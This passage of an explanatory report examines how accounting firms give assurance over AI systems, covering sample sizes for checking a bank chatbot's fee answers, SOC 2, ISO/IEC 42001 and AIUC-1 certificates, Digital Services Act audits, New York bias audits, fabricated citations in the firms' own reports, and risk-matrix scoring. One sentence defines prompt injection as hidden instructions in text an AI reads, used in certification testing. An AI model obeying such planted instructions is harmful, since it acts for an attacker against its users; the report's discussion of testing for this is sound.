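The practitioner can also test the result directly, which auditors call substantive testing. Auditors have to do this when they cannot rely on a company's controls. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) cites the online retailer Zalando, whose auditors never found its controls sufficient to support an opinion. No platform's auditor could rely on controls alone for the rules on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see.

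To form a conclusion, the practitioner decides whether the faults are serious enough to matter to the intended users. If one criterion has a serious fault, the conclusion may be clean "except for" that criterion. Widespread faults lead to an adverse conclusion. If the practitioner could not get enough evidence, the report should give no conclusion, which accountants call a disclaimer.

Finally, the firm limits who may rely on the report. If only the bank and the supermarket chain understand the criteria, the firm restricts the report to them and may state that it accepts no responsibility to anyone else. A shopper who loses money because the chatbot misstated a fee would then probably have little claim against the firm, even if the bank's website mentions the report.

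### What 60 correct answers prove

The figures in this example are illustrative. The chatbot gives about 100,000 answers a year. The firm draws 60 of them at random, compares them with the bank's fee schedule and finds no errors.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that any one answer is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that all 60 are correct is (1 − p)^60. For 95% confidence, the firm looks for the error rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

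(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The true error rate could therefore be as high as about 4.9%, or some 4,900 wrong answers in 100,000. It may be much lower, even zero, but 60 answers are too few to support the bank's 1% criterion at this level of confidence, even if every one is right. The firm would need about 300 answers without an error to support a limit of 1%, and about 3,000 to support 0.1%. A single error among the 60 would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

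The calculation also assumes that the firm recognises every error. If its staff miss one wrong answer in five, the limit rises to about 6.1%. The sample covers only the versions of the chatbot that gave those answers. An average error rate can also hide a serious problem with unusual questions. A chatbot that is wrong every time someone asks about a dead relative's account could easily pass, because 60 random answers might include none on that subject.

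Checking that staff reviewed the chatbot every week establishes still less about its answers. The reviewers read 20 answers a week, about 1% of the total. A reviewer who approved all 20 without opening the fee schedule would leave the same signature as one who checked each answer carefully. If the firm tests only for the signature, its report can establish that staff signed off on the reviews, but almost nothing about whether the chatbot gave correct answers about fees.

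The weekly review can still be valuable because it continues after the firm has left and after the bank updates the chatbot. It also covers 1,040 answers a year, so its results could be better evidence than the firm's own 60. To use them, the firm would have to repeat some of the reviews and confirm that the reviewers catch mistakes. That takes more work than inspecting signatures, and the bank has to agree to pay for it.

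### Four kinds of report

Companies that want to show their AI is under control can choose among several kinds of reports and certificates. The table compares four of them by what each tests.

| Type | Benchmark | What the assessor tests | What can remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report under ISAE 3000 or US attestation standards | Any suitable criteria that the parties choose | Controls, management's claims or measured performance, depending on the criteria | Anything outside the criteria |
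| SOC 2 report | The AICPA's criteria for security and, if the company chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Controls at a company that provides services to others | Whether an AI system's answers are right |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The standard's requirements for managing AI | Whether the organisation has the required policies, risk assessments and reviews, and follows them | How well any particular model performs |
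| AIUC-1 certificate | A standard for AI agents | The agent's behaviour in technical tests, and the controls around it | Error rates in everyday use |

A SOC 2 report is issued under the US attestation standards, using criteria already chosen. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six months or a year. A buyer who learns only that a supplier "has SOC 2" doesn't know which type it is or whether the chatbot was in scope. The full report would show both, but firms restrict it to customers and others who know enough to interpret it.

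An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit each year. It covers how the organisation manages AI, so a bank could hold one while its chatbot gave poor answers, if the bank had assessed that risk and followed its own process for dealing with it.

AIUC-1 comes closest to testing behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed it with security specialists from large companies, and it covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its American firm was the first of the Big Four to gain the certificate, for its AI platform aIQ Capture. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests. Some checked whether it would invent facts or produce unsafe content. Others used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions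 in the text that an AI system reads.

Hundreds of deliberate attacks can reveal weaknesses that 60 routine answers would not, but KPMG's announcement gives neither the number of tests the platform failed nor the standard for passing. Because testers selected the 900 attacks rather than sampling ordinary use at random, the results can't be used to estimate the platform's usual error rate. If the platform had answered 900 randomly chosen questions without an error, its true error rate would probably be below about 0.3%.

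AIUC and KPMG also have overlapping interests in the certificate. AIUC sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. It has a reason to be strict because it pays if a certified agent it has insured goes wrong, but it also earns more when more companies seek certificates. KPMG is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". KPMG could eventually be a certified company, a contributor to the standard and a seller of related services.

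### Assurance over a model

Pragasen Morgan of EY told Kissin in June 2025 that the firm was not ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, and added that "neither would any of the other Big Four firms . . . just yet".

The firms have launched several services since then, but PwC UK's formal assurance covers controls, and KPMG's relies on existing standards such as SOC 2. AIUC-1 has made technical testing of agents more common, but KPMG was the company assessed in that case and did not sign the conclusion. Morgan's statement therefore still appears to hold at the end of 2026.

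Since no standard promises complete assurance, a fairer test of progress would be whether a Big Four firm will give reasonable assurance that a named version of a chatbot misstates fees in no more than 1% of answers. ISAE 3000 does not rule this out. The firm would need a few hundred correctly graded answers, a client willing to disclose the result, and enough confidence in its sampling to accept the liability.

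### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an outside auditor every year. The audits cover the algorithms that recommend posts and select advertisements, as well as much that has nothing to do with AI, such as how quickly a platform deals with complaints.

The Act bars a firm from auditing a company if it sold that company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and from selling it such services in the 12 months after. An auditor may not do these audits for the same company for more than ten consecutive years or charge a fee that depends on the result. KPMG (2025) reviewed the first round of published reports and found that they include documents in which the auditors attest that they meet the Act's conditions.

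Most platforms hired a Big Four firm for their first DSA audits. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists the auditors of eight social media services. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. Of the eight, only X (formerly Twitter) chose a firm outside the Big Four, FTI Consulting.

The next table uses KPMG's figures for the first two rounds. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it was partly assessing its own market.

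| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall | 16 | 19 |
| Positive overall, with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Fully positive overall | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall results look much worse than the results for single obligations because one failure is generally enough for a negative overall opinion. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations in the first round, so a platform could meet almost all of them and still fail. The percentages for single obligations slightly overstate compliance because they exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. Two more services, the marketplace Temu and the adult site XNXX, had not published a report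 by December 2025.

Auditors found the most faults where the duty was specific. In 2025, 43% of conclusions were negative on whether platforms promptly told people their decision about a reported post and how to challenge it. An auditor can check this by comparing dates and reading messages. The duty to assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or children, is much vaguer. Only 5% of conclusions on it were negative, while 45% were positive with comments and 18% of auditors reached no conclusion. The low failure rate may reflect the difficulty of defining failure more than how well platforms assess risk.

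Holznagel mainly criticizes the criteria EY used in its audit of Facebook. EY copied the text of the law and, where available, added the definition that Facebook's managers used. In one rule on complaints, Facebook interpreted "without undue delay" as 72 hours. It treated a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocked the user for 24 hours. Under its contract, EY would not give legal interpretations, and Holznagel found no case in which EY called a definition inadequate. An auditor that accepts the company's definition tests whether the company follows its own rules, which may be easier to satisfy than the law. Publishing the definitions is still useful, because regulators can now challenge them.

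EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, because the European Commission was investigating those matters and might find contrary evidence. These were often the subjects on which readers most needed an independent view. EY said Facebook had cooperated fully, so its omissions were not due to a lack of access.

The firms were even more cautious about algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithmic systems, and KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documents, and confirmed that the main factors in its recommendations matched those YouTube had published. This establishes that YouTube described those factors accurately, but not whether the system promotes harmful videos.

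The same distinction matters for the improvement in 2025. Auditors reached no negative conclusions that year on the rules specific to recommender systems, after failing between 13% and 25% of services on them a year earlier. Those rules require platforms to explain their recommendations and, for the largest platforms, to offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. A platform can do both and still have an addictive feed. Some campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember when a user had chosen the version without profiling, but EY's first audits did not treat this as a problem.

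Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how selected audit reports dealt with recommendations, the profiling of minors and advertising based on sensitive data. They note that little is known about how well such audits ensure compliance. More direct testing would help. For example, an auditor could create test accounts, choose the feed without profiling and record what appears over several weeks. Holznagel found few signs of tests on that scale. One reported check of Facebook's system for reporting illegal content involved a single submission.

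### X's change of auditor

FTI Consulting audited X differently. It continued to audit matters that the Commission was investigating and reported that it had "not seen evidence" of robust and effective risk assessments. It also used published readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear, so readers could see the standard it applied. FTI found many more faults than the Big Four found at other platforms, though X may also have had more faults.

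X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO and did not work towards carrying out FTI's recommendations, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The next report, published by X (2025), covers the ten months to 30 June 2025. KPMG's review counts no negative conclusions on individual obligations, but the report's overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's open investigations. At Facebook and Instagram, similar investigations led the auditor to give no overall opinion. The two auditors handled the same difficulty differently, so a reader who compared only the overall results would think X had done worse.

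In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120m, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential information and was hard to use. BDO did not necessarily miss the problem, since it may have declined to reach a conclusion on matters under investigation. But the sequence is consistent with the concern that companies will replace a strict auditor. The Act's independence terms did nothing to prevent this, because they restrict what else an auditor sells but let the platform choose its auditor.

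It also complicates the accounting firms' claim that their standards set them apart. A consultancy produced the most searching of the first-round audits that Holznagel compared. But one audit of an unusual company cannot show that consultancies do better in general.

### How the European audits are changing

Clearer criteria should make later audits more informative. The Digital Services Act requires "appropriate and proportionate" protection for minors, which almost any platform could claim to provide. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines under which a user's own statement of age is no longer sufficient. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff in *Compact*, expects auditors to use the guidelines as a benchmark, though they are not binding. Starting with the 2025–26 round, audits also cover a code of conduct on disinformation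 for platforms that have signed it.

Google explains in its response to its second audit that when a conclusion is less than fully positive, the auditor should recommend specific changes and, where applicable, a timetable. These recommendations make the reports more useful than a simple pass or fail. They also create a mild self-review threat, because the same firm may return the next year to test a change it recommended.

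Platforms were publishing their third round of reports at the end of 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and built a searchable library for comparing them. The audits will soon cover a general-purpose chatbot for the first time. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. ChatGPT's auditor will have to decide whether to follow the Big Four's earlier practice of giving no assurance on the algorithm, which is most of ChatGPT's service.

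### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a much narrower audit of AI hiring tools. Since July 2023, the city has enforced the law's requirement that employers using such a tool obtain a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the tool's supplier or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer or supplier can still choose and pay the auditor.

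Because the law specifies the calculation, the auditor has less to interpret than in Europe. The result measures how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, but not whether it picks good employees or disadvantages older or disabled applicants.

Few employers have published these audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers without a report were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law.

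Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common threshold for spotting possible discrimination. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result could stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply, and then would not publish its figures.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of those may have an explanation. Even so, the gap suggests that few violations were known because scrutiny had been limited. Backchecks in Gujarat similarly exposed pollution that routine audits had missed.

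### Errors in the firms' own reports

The firms that sell AI assurance have also published work containing errors that appear to come from AI. The most serious case was a report Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which hired the firm in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The report, published in July 2025, contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment and cited academic papers that do not exist, according to the Associated Press's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, noticed the errors and alerted the media.

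Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025 and refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the roughly A$440,000 contract, CFO Dive reported. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI. The department maintained that "the substance" of the review had not changed. It also called the work an "independent assurance review", which makes the case closer to the services discussed here than an ordinary consulting report. The next month, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) described false citations in a Deloitte report on nurse and doctor shortages for a Canadian provincial government. Some credited real researchers with studies they had not written.

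In 2026, EY and KPMG withdrew reports they had published to promote their expertise. GPTZero raised both cases. It sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, so it benefits from finding them. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined a 44-page report by EY's Canadian firm on fraud in customer loyalty schemes. EY's report gave $200bn as the value of all loyalty points in one place and of unused points in another. Of its 27 sources, 16 were invented, misattributed or linked to missing pages, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*. EY removed the report and said it was unconnected to client work.

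KPMG's report concerned AI agents, a subject on which it advises clients. The second investigation in GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* series found that only five of the report's 45 citations accurately cited real sources. Another 28 appeared to match real sources but had altered titles or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace. The false claims in the text matter more than the citation errors. In one passage, KPMG described a Japanese railway's use of AI agents and cited a 2019 press release that did not mention AI.

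Some of the organisations that KPMG described also disputed its account, according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. UBS called the claims about its AI agents "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and the health service in Greater Manchester objected to claims about them. These denials are stronger evidence than the results from GPTZero's software, because the organisations know which systems they use. KPMG took the report down while it investigated.

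A similar case at PwC came to light in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* that four reports from the firm's Middle East business contained false footnotes and misattributed claims. One link still had a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT.

These cases are good evidence that review before publication failed at all four networks. A reviewer who opened the links would have found many of the faults. EY's report named two partners and a senior manager as its authors. An assurance practitioner who tested only whether a partner had approved each report could have found every approval in place.

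The cases do not show how often the firms make such errors. GPTZero searched public reports for suspicious citations and published the bad ones, and nobody has checked a random sample of the firms' work. Marketing reports also do not show how the firms perform formal assurance, which has its own rules on evidence, documentation and review. Deloitte's Australian review is harder to discount, because a government paid for it and could have used it to decide how to treat people on welfare.

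In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council warned that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits (Fortune, 2025). The warning does not mean that the tools had made audits worse.

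## How consultancy frameworks become company risk registers

The criteria for an assurance report often come from risks the company has already written down. Large companies keep these in a risk register, which lists each risk with a score, an owner and one or more controls. A company that has just started using AI has little experience to base this list on, so consultancies' frameworks supply much of it. The choice of framework can therefore affect which risks managers discuss, pay to reduce and later ask an assurance practitioner to test.

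The firms describe similar ways of turning a framework into a risk register. PwC's *Responsible AI* begins with principles, an inventory of the client's AI uses and a set of risk categories. PwC then helps the client sort its AI uses into tiers, match risks with controls and involve its internal auditors. KPMG's American and British firms publish the same guide, which describes the process in more detail.

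### From a principle to a control

The American edition of KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI* divides ten "pillars", such as fairness, privacy and safety, into 18 risk categories. Each category comes with suggested controls, which a company using the framework rewrites as specific instructions for its staff.

Suppose the bank applies the guide to the chatbot that answers questions about fees. An employee worries that a customer in debt might mention suicide and receive a reminder about overdraft charges. The bank files this under safety, in the category "Threat to Humans", which covers threats to "human life and well-being". The guide's next column narrows the category to a "lack of human intervention" and lists as controls a policy on disclosing AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, and a team of human moderators who reply to reports of misuse or wrong answers. Neither would prevent the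 first harmful reply, and a customer in distress may never report it.

Under another safety category, the guide suggests continuously checking the system's outputs for harmful content, which would suit the chatbot better. The bank's protection therefore depends partly on which category an employee chooses for the risk. KPMG describes its list as illustrative and incomplete, tells companies to adapt it, and sells help with doing so.

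A template can spread mistakes too. KPMG's American edition defines safety as protecting people, businesses and property from harm. The British edition (2026) gives safety the same definition as security, which is protecting AI systems from bad actors and other threats. This is probably a copying error, and "Threat to Humans" still appears underneath. But a company that copied only the British definitions would have no principle about protecting people from physical harm.

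### What multiplication does to rare risks

Next, the bank scores the risk. Many companies use a risk matrix, in which they rate likelihood and impact, usually from 1 to 5, and multiply the two. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes this method for AI. The bank's risk committee gives the chatbot risk a 2 for likelihood, because nobody has reported such a case, and a 5 for impact, because someone could die. The bank acts only on scores of 12 or more, so it accepts this risk, which scores 10, and plans to review it next year.

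| Entry in the register | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Action required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot misstates a fee | 5 | 3 | 15 | Yes |
| Staff paste customer data into an outside AI tool | 4 | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| Chatbot replies harmfully to a customer who mentions suicide | 2 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Chatbot is offline for an hour | 5 | 2 | 10 | No |

Under this rule, a risk with a likelihood of 1 or 2 can never require action, because it can score at most 10. The score would not change even if the committee discovered that the harm would be far worse than it had assumed. The matrix also gives a possible death the same rank as an hour's outage.

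The deeper problem is that the ratings are only ranks. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily twice as high. Suppose a 2 stands for a 5% chance in a year and a 4 for a 60% chance, while an impact of 3 means a loss of £200,000 and an impact of 5 a loss of £10m. The expected losses are:

- likelihood 2, impact 5 (score 10): 0.05 × £10m = £500,000
- likelihood 4, impact 3 (score 12): 0.60 × £200,000 = £120,000

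The bank would act on the second risk and accept the first, although the first has about four times the expected loss. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reviews faults of this kind and cites work by Anthony Cox showing that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance. This can happen when more severe risks tend to be less frequent, which is common.

The top of the scale also hides differences. If an impact of 5 means any loss of £10m or more, a £10m loss and a £1bn loss receive the same rating. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that such rankings can mask a risk many times larger than all the others.

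Companies have reasons to keep using the matrix. It is quick, and people from different departments can understand it. There may also be no data to support a more exact method for rare AI failures. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), which is about developers trying to build human-level AI, accepts that catastrophic risks may be extremely hard to evaluate. It suggests giving impact more weight than likelihood.

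Other fields have made similar changes. *From intra- to extra-uterine*, a study of how to move a baby from the womb to artificial life support, raised the weight of its top severity rating from 4 to 12. If the bank also tripled its top impact rating, from 5 to 15, the chatbot risk would score 30 and rank first.

Australasian pathology laboratories multiply the score by a third rating, for how hard an incident is to detect. *Review of current incidents and risk calculations* explains that an event may seem rare only because nobody notices it. If the bank rated a harmful reply 5 for detection difficulty and a wrong fee 2, the harmful reply's score would rise from 10 to 50 and the wrong fee's from 15 to 30, reversing their order. For AI, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes likelihood levels spaced a factor of ten apart and a severity scale that runs up to global catastrophe.

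A more complex formula helps only if people can justify the numbers they put into it. One AI developer scores hazards from 1 to 64 by combining their frequency, duration, speed of onset, detectability and predictability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that developer 0% on how precisely it defined its method, because it had not explained how it arrived at the ratings. The bank could fix its main problem more simply, by sending every risk with an impact of 5 to the board, whatever its likelihood.

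### Risks that are hard to test

A register normally lists a control for each important risk, and a control can lower a risk's score without lowering the danger. Companies often score a risk twice, first without controls (the inherent risk) and then with them (the residual risk). Suppose the committee first rates the likelihood of a harmful reply at 3, for a score of 15. It then lists the moderators as a control and lowers the likelihood to 2, for a residual score of 10. The risk drops off the action list, even though the moderators step in only after someone has complained.

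When nobody knows of a good control for a risk, the manager responsible has no progress to report and may be tempted to reword the risk until an existing control fits. For example, "the chatbot may harm a vulnerable customer" could become "the bank may fail to respond to complaints about the chatbot", which an auditor can check by comparing dates.

Long before companies had AI risk registers, Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *Making Things Auditable* (1996) and *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits change the organisations they examine. In his account, managers create records and procedures that auditors can check, and auditors come to examine those systems more than the work itself.

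If the argument holds for AI, companies expecting outside assurance will move money towards controls that leave evidence, even when other measures would prevent more harm. Researchers could test this by tracking companies' spending and AI incidents before and after they first buy assurance, and comparing the changes with those at similar companies that buy none. If the companies with assurance spent just as much on risks that are hard to test, the prediction would be wrong.

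The worked examples at the end of KPMG's guide give mixed support to Power's argument. The guide turns five suggested controls into detailed instructions, and two of these check how the AI performs. In one, the system's owner reviews a sample of outputs every quarter and withdraws the system immediately after a major discrepancy. In the other, staff test for errors whenever they change the system.

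The other three controls are easier to audit than to link to a reduction in harm. For biased AI, developers take an annual course and must score at least 85% in a test. An auditor can check those scores, but they don't show whether the model treats people fairly. For inaccurate answers, the system displays a disclaimer. For data collection, the guide first recommends letting users opt out of personalisation, but the detailed version blocks anyone who does not click "I acknowledge". This creates a record of consent but removes the opt-out.

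### Boards, maturity surveys and software

Directors usually see a summary of the register. If the bank's board receives only the risks that score 12 or more, it will read about wrong fees and pasted data but will not know that the committee discussed a possible suicide. A director could ask about the lower-scoring risks, but would need to know that they had been left out.

The consultancy may also compare the bank with its peers through a maturity survey, which grades how developed a company's practices are. EY's *Responsible AI services* describes an assessment of six areas, including strategy, policies, training and third-party risk, that ends with maturity levels and an improvement plan. High marks, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, would reveal little about the chatbot's replies. The surveys also help define good practice. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and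 colleagues, 2025) sets out a maturity model and survey that Stanford researchers developed with staff from Accenture, which sells advice on AI governance and employed four of the paper's seven authors.

A framework can then become the benchmark for a review. EY's *Global Responsible AI Framework*, a case study on the British government's website, describes how the firm used its framework to review AI governance at a global biopharmaceutical company. The company's AI governance lead said the "EY audit" had revealed gaps and allowed the company to set minimum requirements for teams working with AI. This is direct evidence that a framework changed a client's rules, though it comes from the firm that sold the work. Although the client called the review an audit, it ended in recommendations to management, so it was advice in the sense used here.

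A framework is harder to ignore once it is built into software. KPMG's *Technology enabled AI Governance* (2025) describes how the firm built its ten pillars and its library of risks and controls into a platform from OneTrust, a maker of compliance software. Staff enter each AI system through a questionnaire, and the platform automates the risk assessment and displays the results on dashboards. SecurityBrief reported in May 2025 that KPMG had also combined its framework with a product from ServiceNow, which sells workflow software. Managers who fill in a form may find no suitable field for an unusual risk that they could have noted in the margin of a document.

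These tools also simplify risk ratings. PwC recommends a decision tree to turn a "complex multidimensional AI risk rating framework" into yes/no and high/low answers. That makes the ratings more consistent and easier to explain. But if an early question asks whether a system makes decisions about customers, the bank's chatbot could be rated low-risk before anyone considers what customers might tell it.

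Deloitte (2026) launched ControlCatalyst.AI on 5 August for internal audit, compliance and similar teams. It uses AI to draft tables of risks and controls, write test steps and carry out much of the testing, so people can concentrate on possible exceptions. Deloitte developed the software using its Trustworthy AI framework, but the framework may have governed only how Deloitte built the tool, without the tool copying its categories into clients' registers. KPMG's arrangement with OneTrust is a clearer example of a framework becoming software.

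### How COSO became the standard

The main precedent comes from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. Five American accounting and finance associations, including the AICPA, fund COSO and formed it in 1985 to support former SEC commissioner James Treadway's inquiry into fraudulent accounts. In 1992 COSO published *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, written by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand, which later merged into PwC. PwC later wrote COSO's 2004 framework for enterprise risk management, which covers risks to all of a company's goals. It also wrote the revised versions of the internal control framework in 2013 and the risk management framework in 2017.

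COSO's internal control framework was voluntary for its first decade. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act then required managers to assess their controls over financial reporting, but did not name a framework. In 2003 the SEC told them to use a recognised framework that had been opened to public comment, and said that COSO's qualified, as did British and Canadian alternatives. But in 2004 the PCAOB based its first standard for auditing these controls on COSO's framework, so a company that chose another would have made its auditor's work harder. Nearly all American listed companies now use COSO's.

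Coopers & Lybrand, an accounting firm, had therefore written the criteria that it and its rivals would be paid to test at thousands of companies. It could not have planned this ten years before the Act. COSO also consulted the public on its drafts, which a firm need not do with its own framework. The case suggests that a framework becomes nearly universal when regulators and auditors adopt it, and that being first and well known helps.

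Staff of the large firms have also helped write COSO's papers on AI. Three people from Deloitte wrote the first, in 2021, which applied COSO's enterprise risk framework to AI, according to TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*. The second, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett et al., 2026), appeared in February and applied the five components and 17 principles of COSO's internal control framework to systems that produce text, images or code. Three of its five authors were academics, one worked for EY and one for Meta.

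The 2026 paper recommends that companies list their AI uses, consider the likelihood and impact of each risk, and design controls for "significant risks", but it does not recommend multiplying the two ratings. Some of its recommendations would help with the chatbot, such as asking "What if...?" to find unusual cases and updating the register whenever a model changes instead of once a year. But if the bank judges significance by its threshold of 12, the harmful reply would still get no new control.

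COSO's AI guidance has the most force where AI affects the accounts, because section 404 applies there. Under the guidance, management "relies" on AI when its output forms part of the evidence for a financial control. If AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves the matches using only its output, the company should record the model version and instructions, and keep enough evidence for an auditor. If someone independently repeats a sample of the matches, the company may need less documentation. The bank's model for estimating bad loans could fall under these rules, but the bank faces no comparable legal pressure to apply COSO's guidance to a chatbot's replies about debt.

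### Why registers may grow alike

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained this kind of convergence by arguing that organisations in the same field grow alike even when doing so does not make them more efficient. Laws and powerful partners can force them to conform, they imitate others when unsure what works, and their professionals share training and networks. DiMaggio and Powell named consulting firms among the organisations that spread a few models widely.

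COSO's AI guidance has spread in much the same way. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) summarised it for clients, as did *COSO issues guidance on GenAI, governance and decision confidence* (2026) from RSM, another accounting network. EY told clients that the guidance required evidence of how AI shapes judgements as well as checks on final results. Deloitte wrote that its own framework had helped some organisations but that companies needed an "industrywide standard", and presented COSO's guidance as that standard. The accounting firm EisnerAmper expects outside auditors to refer to the guidance increasingly when they evaluate AI controls. That gives finance directors good reason to adopt it before they know whether it works.

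Banks with similar chatbots may have similar registers because they face the same risks and laws, so similarity alone would not prove that companies were imitating one another. A better test would compare companies in the same industry that use similar AI but have different advisers. DiMaggio and Powell's theory predicts that clients of the same adviser would have the most similar registers, and that a company's register would become more like a new adviser's framework after it changed advisers. If registers depended more on the AI systems and their past failures than on the adviser, imitation would explain little. Companies rarely publish their registers, so researchers would need a regulator's help or have to rely on the vaguer risk descriptions in annual reports.

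Some similarity between companies' risk registers is useful, because a shared list lets a small company learn from failures elsewhere and lets a regulator compare companies. But if the shared list omits a risk, every company's register may omit it too.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The firms can also influence registers by helping to write official standards. The European Union's AI Act leaves many technical details to JTC 21, a committee run by two private European standards bodies. Once the EU approves one of the committee's standards and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

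The committee does not publish its members' employers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members, mostly through LinkedIn:

| Background | Members identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |

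Deloitte and EY each had several experts. Consultants do not have to disclose publicly whose interests they are paid to represent, so outsiders cannot tell whether they speak for their firm, a client or themselves. The count relies on what people say about themselves online, and it is incomplete, since the European Commission put the number of experts at more than 200.

The official accounts conflict. In January 2025 the European Commission told the campaigners that industry still made up the majority of participants. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it held no official figures. It pointed to the committee's own questionnaire from March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or the categories may differ. A self-employed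 consultant, for example, could count as an independent in one survey and a consultant in the other.

Attendance is also a poor measure of influence. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people actually write the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said companies offer their internal policies as first drafts, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame". A consultancy with a finished framework would have the same advantage, though no public record shows whether Deloitte or EY used it. Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw argue that the Commission should itself oversee politically contested standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*.

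There are some checks. A body representing small businesses leads the working group drafting the risk management standards. EY assessed earlier draft standards for the Commission, but the Commission's own staff are assessing the AI drafts. The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

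For risk registers, the committee's most important dispute was over the meaning of "risk". Large technology companies wanted Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its standard for managing the quality of AI systems, according to an expert who took part. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, partly because "risk" means risk to the organisation in ISO's usage, but risk to people's health, safety and rights in the AI Act.

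The difference changes the bank's score. A harmful reply could lead to a customer's death, which has an impact score of 5. If the register counts only the bank's own losses in compensation and reputation, the committee might choose 3, and the total would fall from 10 to 6. KPMG's guide draws on both ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, so a company that adopts the guide still has to decide whose losses to score.

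## Which AI risks the frameworks cover and whether companies follow them

A company can score and control a risk only after someone has listed it. Companies often take that list from the firms' frameworks, so what the frameworks omit can matter as much as how they score risks. Comparing the frameworks with lists by outside researchers helps to reveal those omissions, and annual reports give some idea of whether companies worry about the same risks as their advisers.

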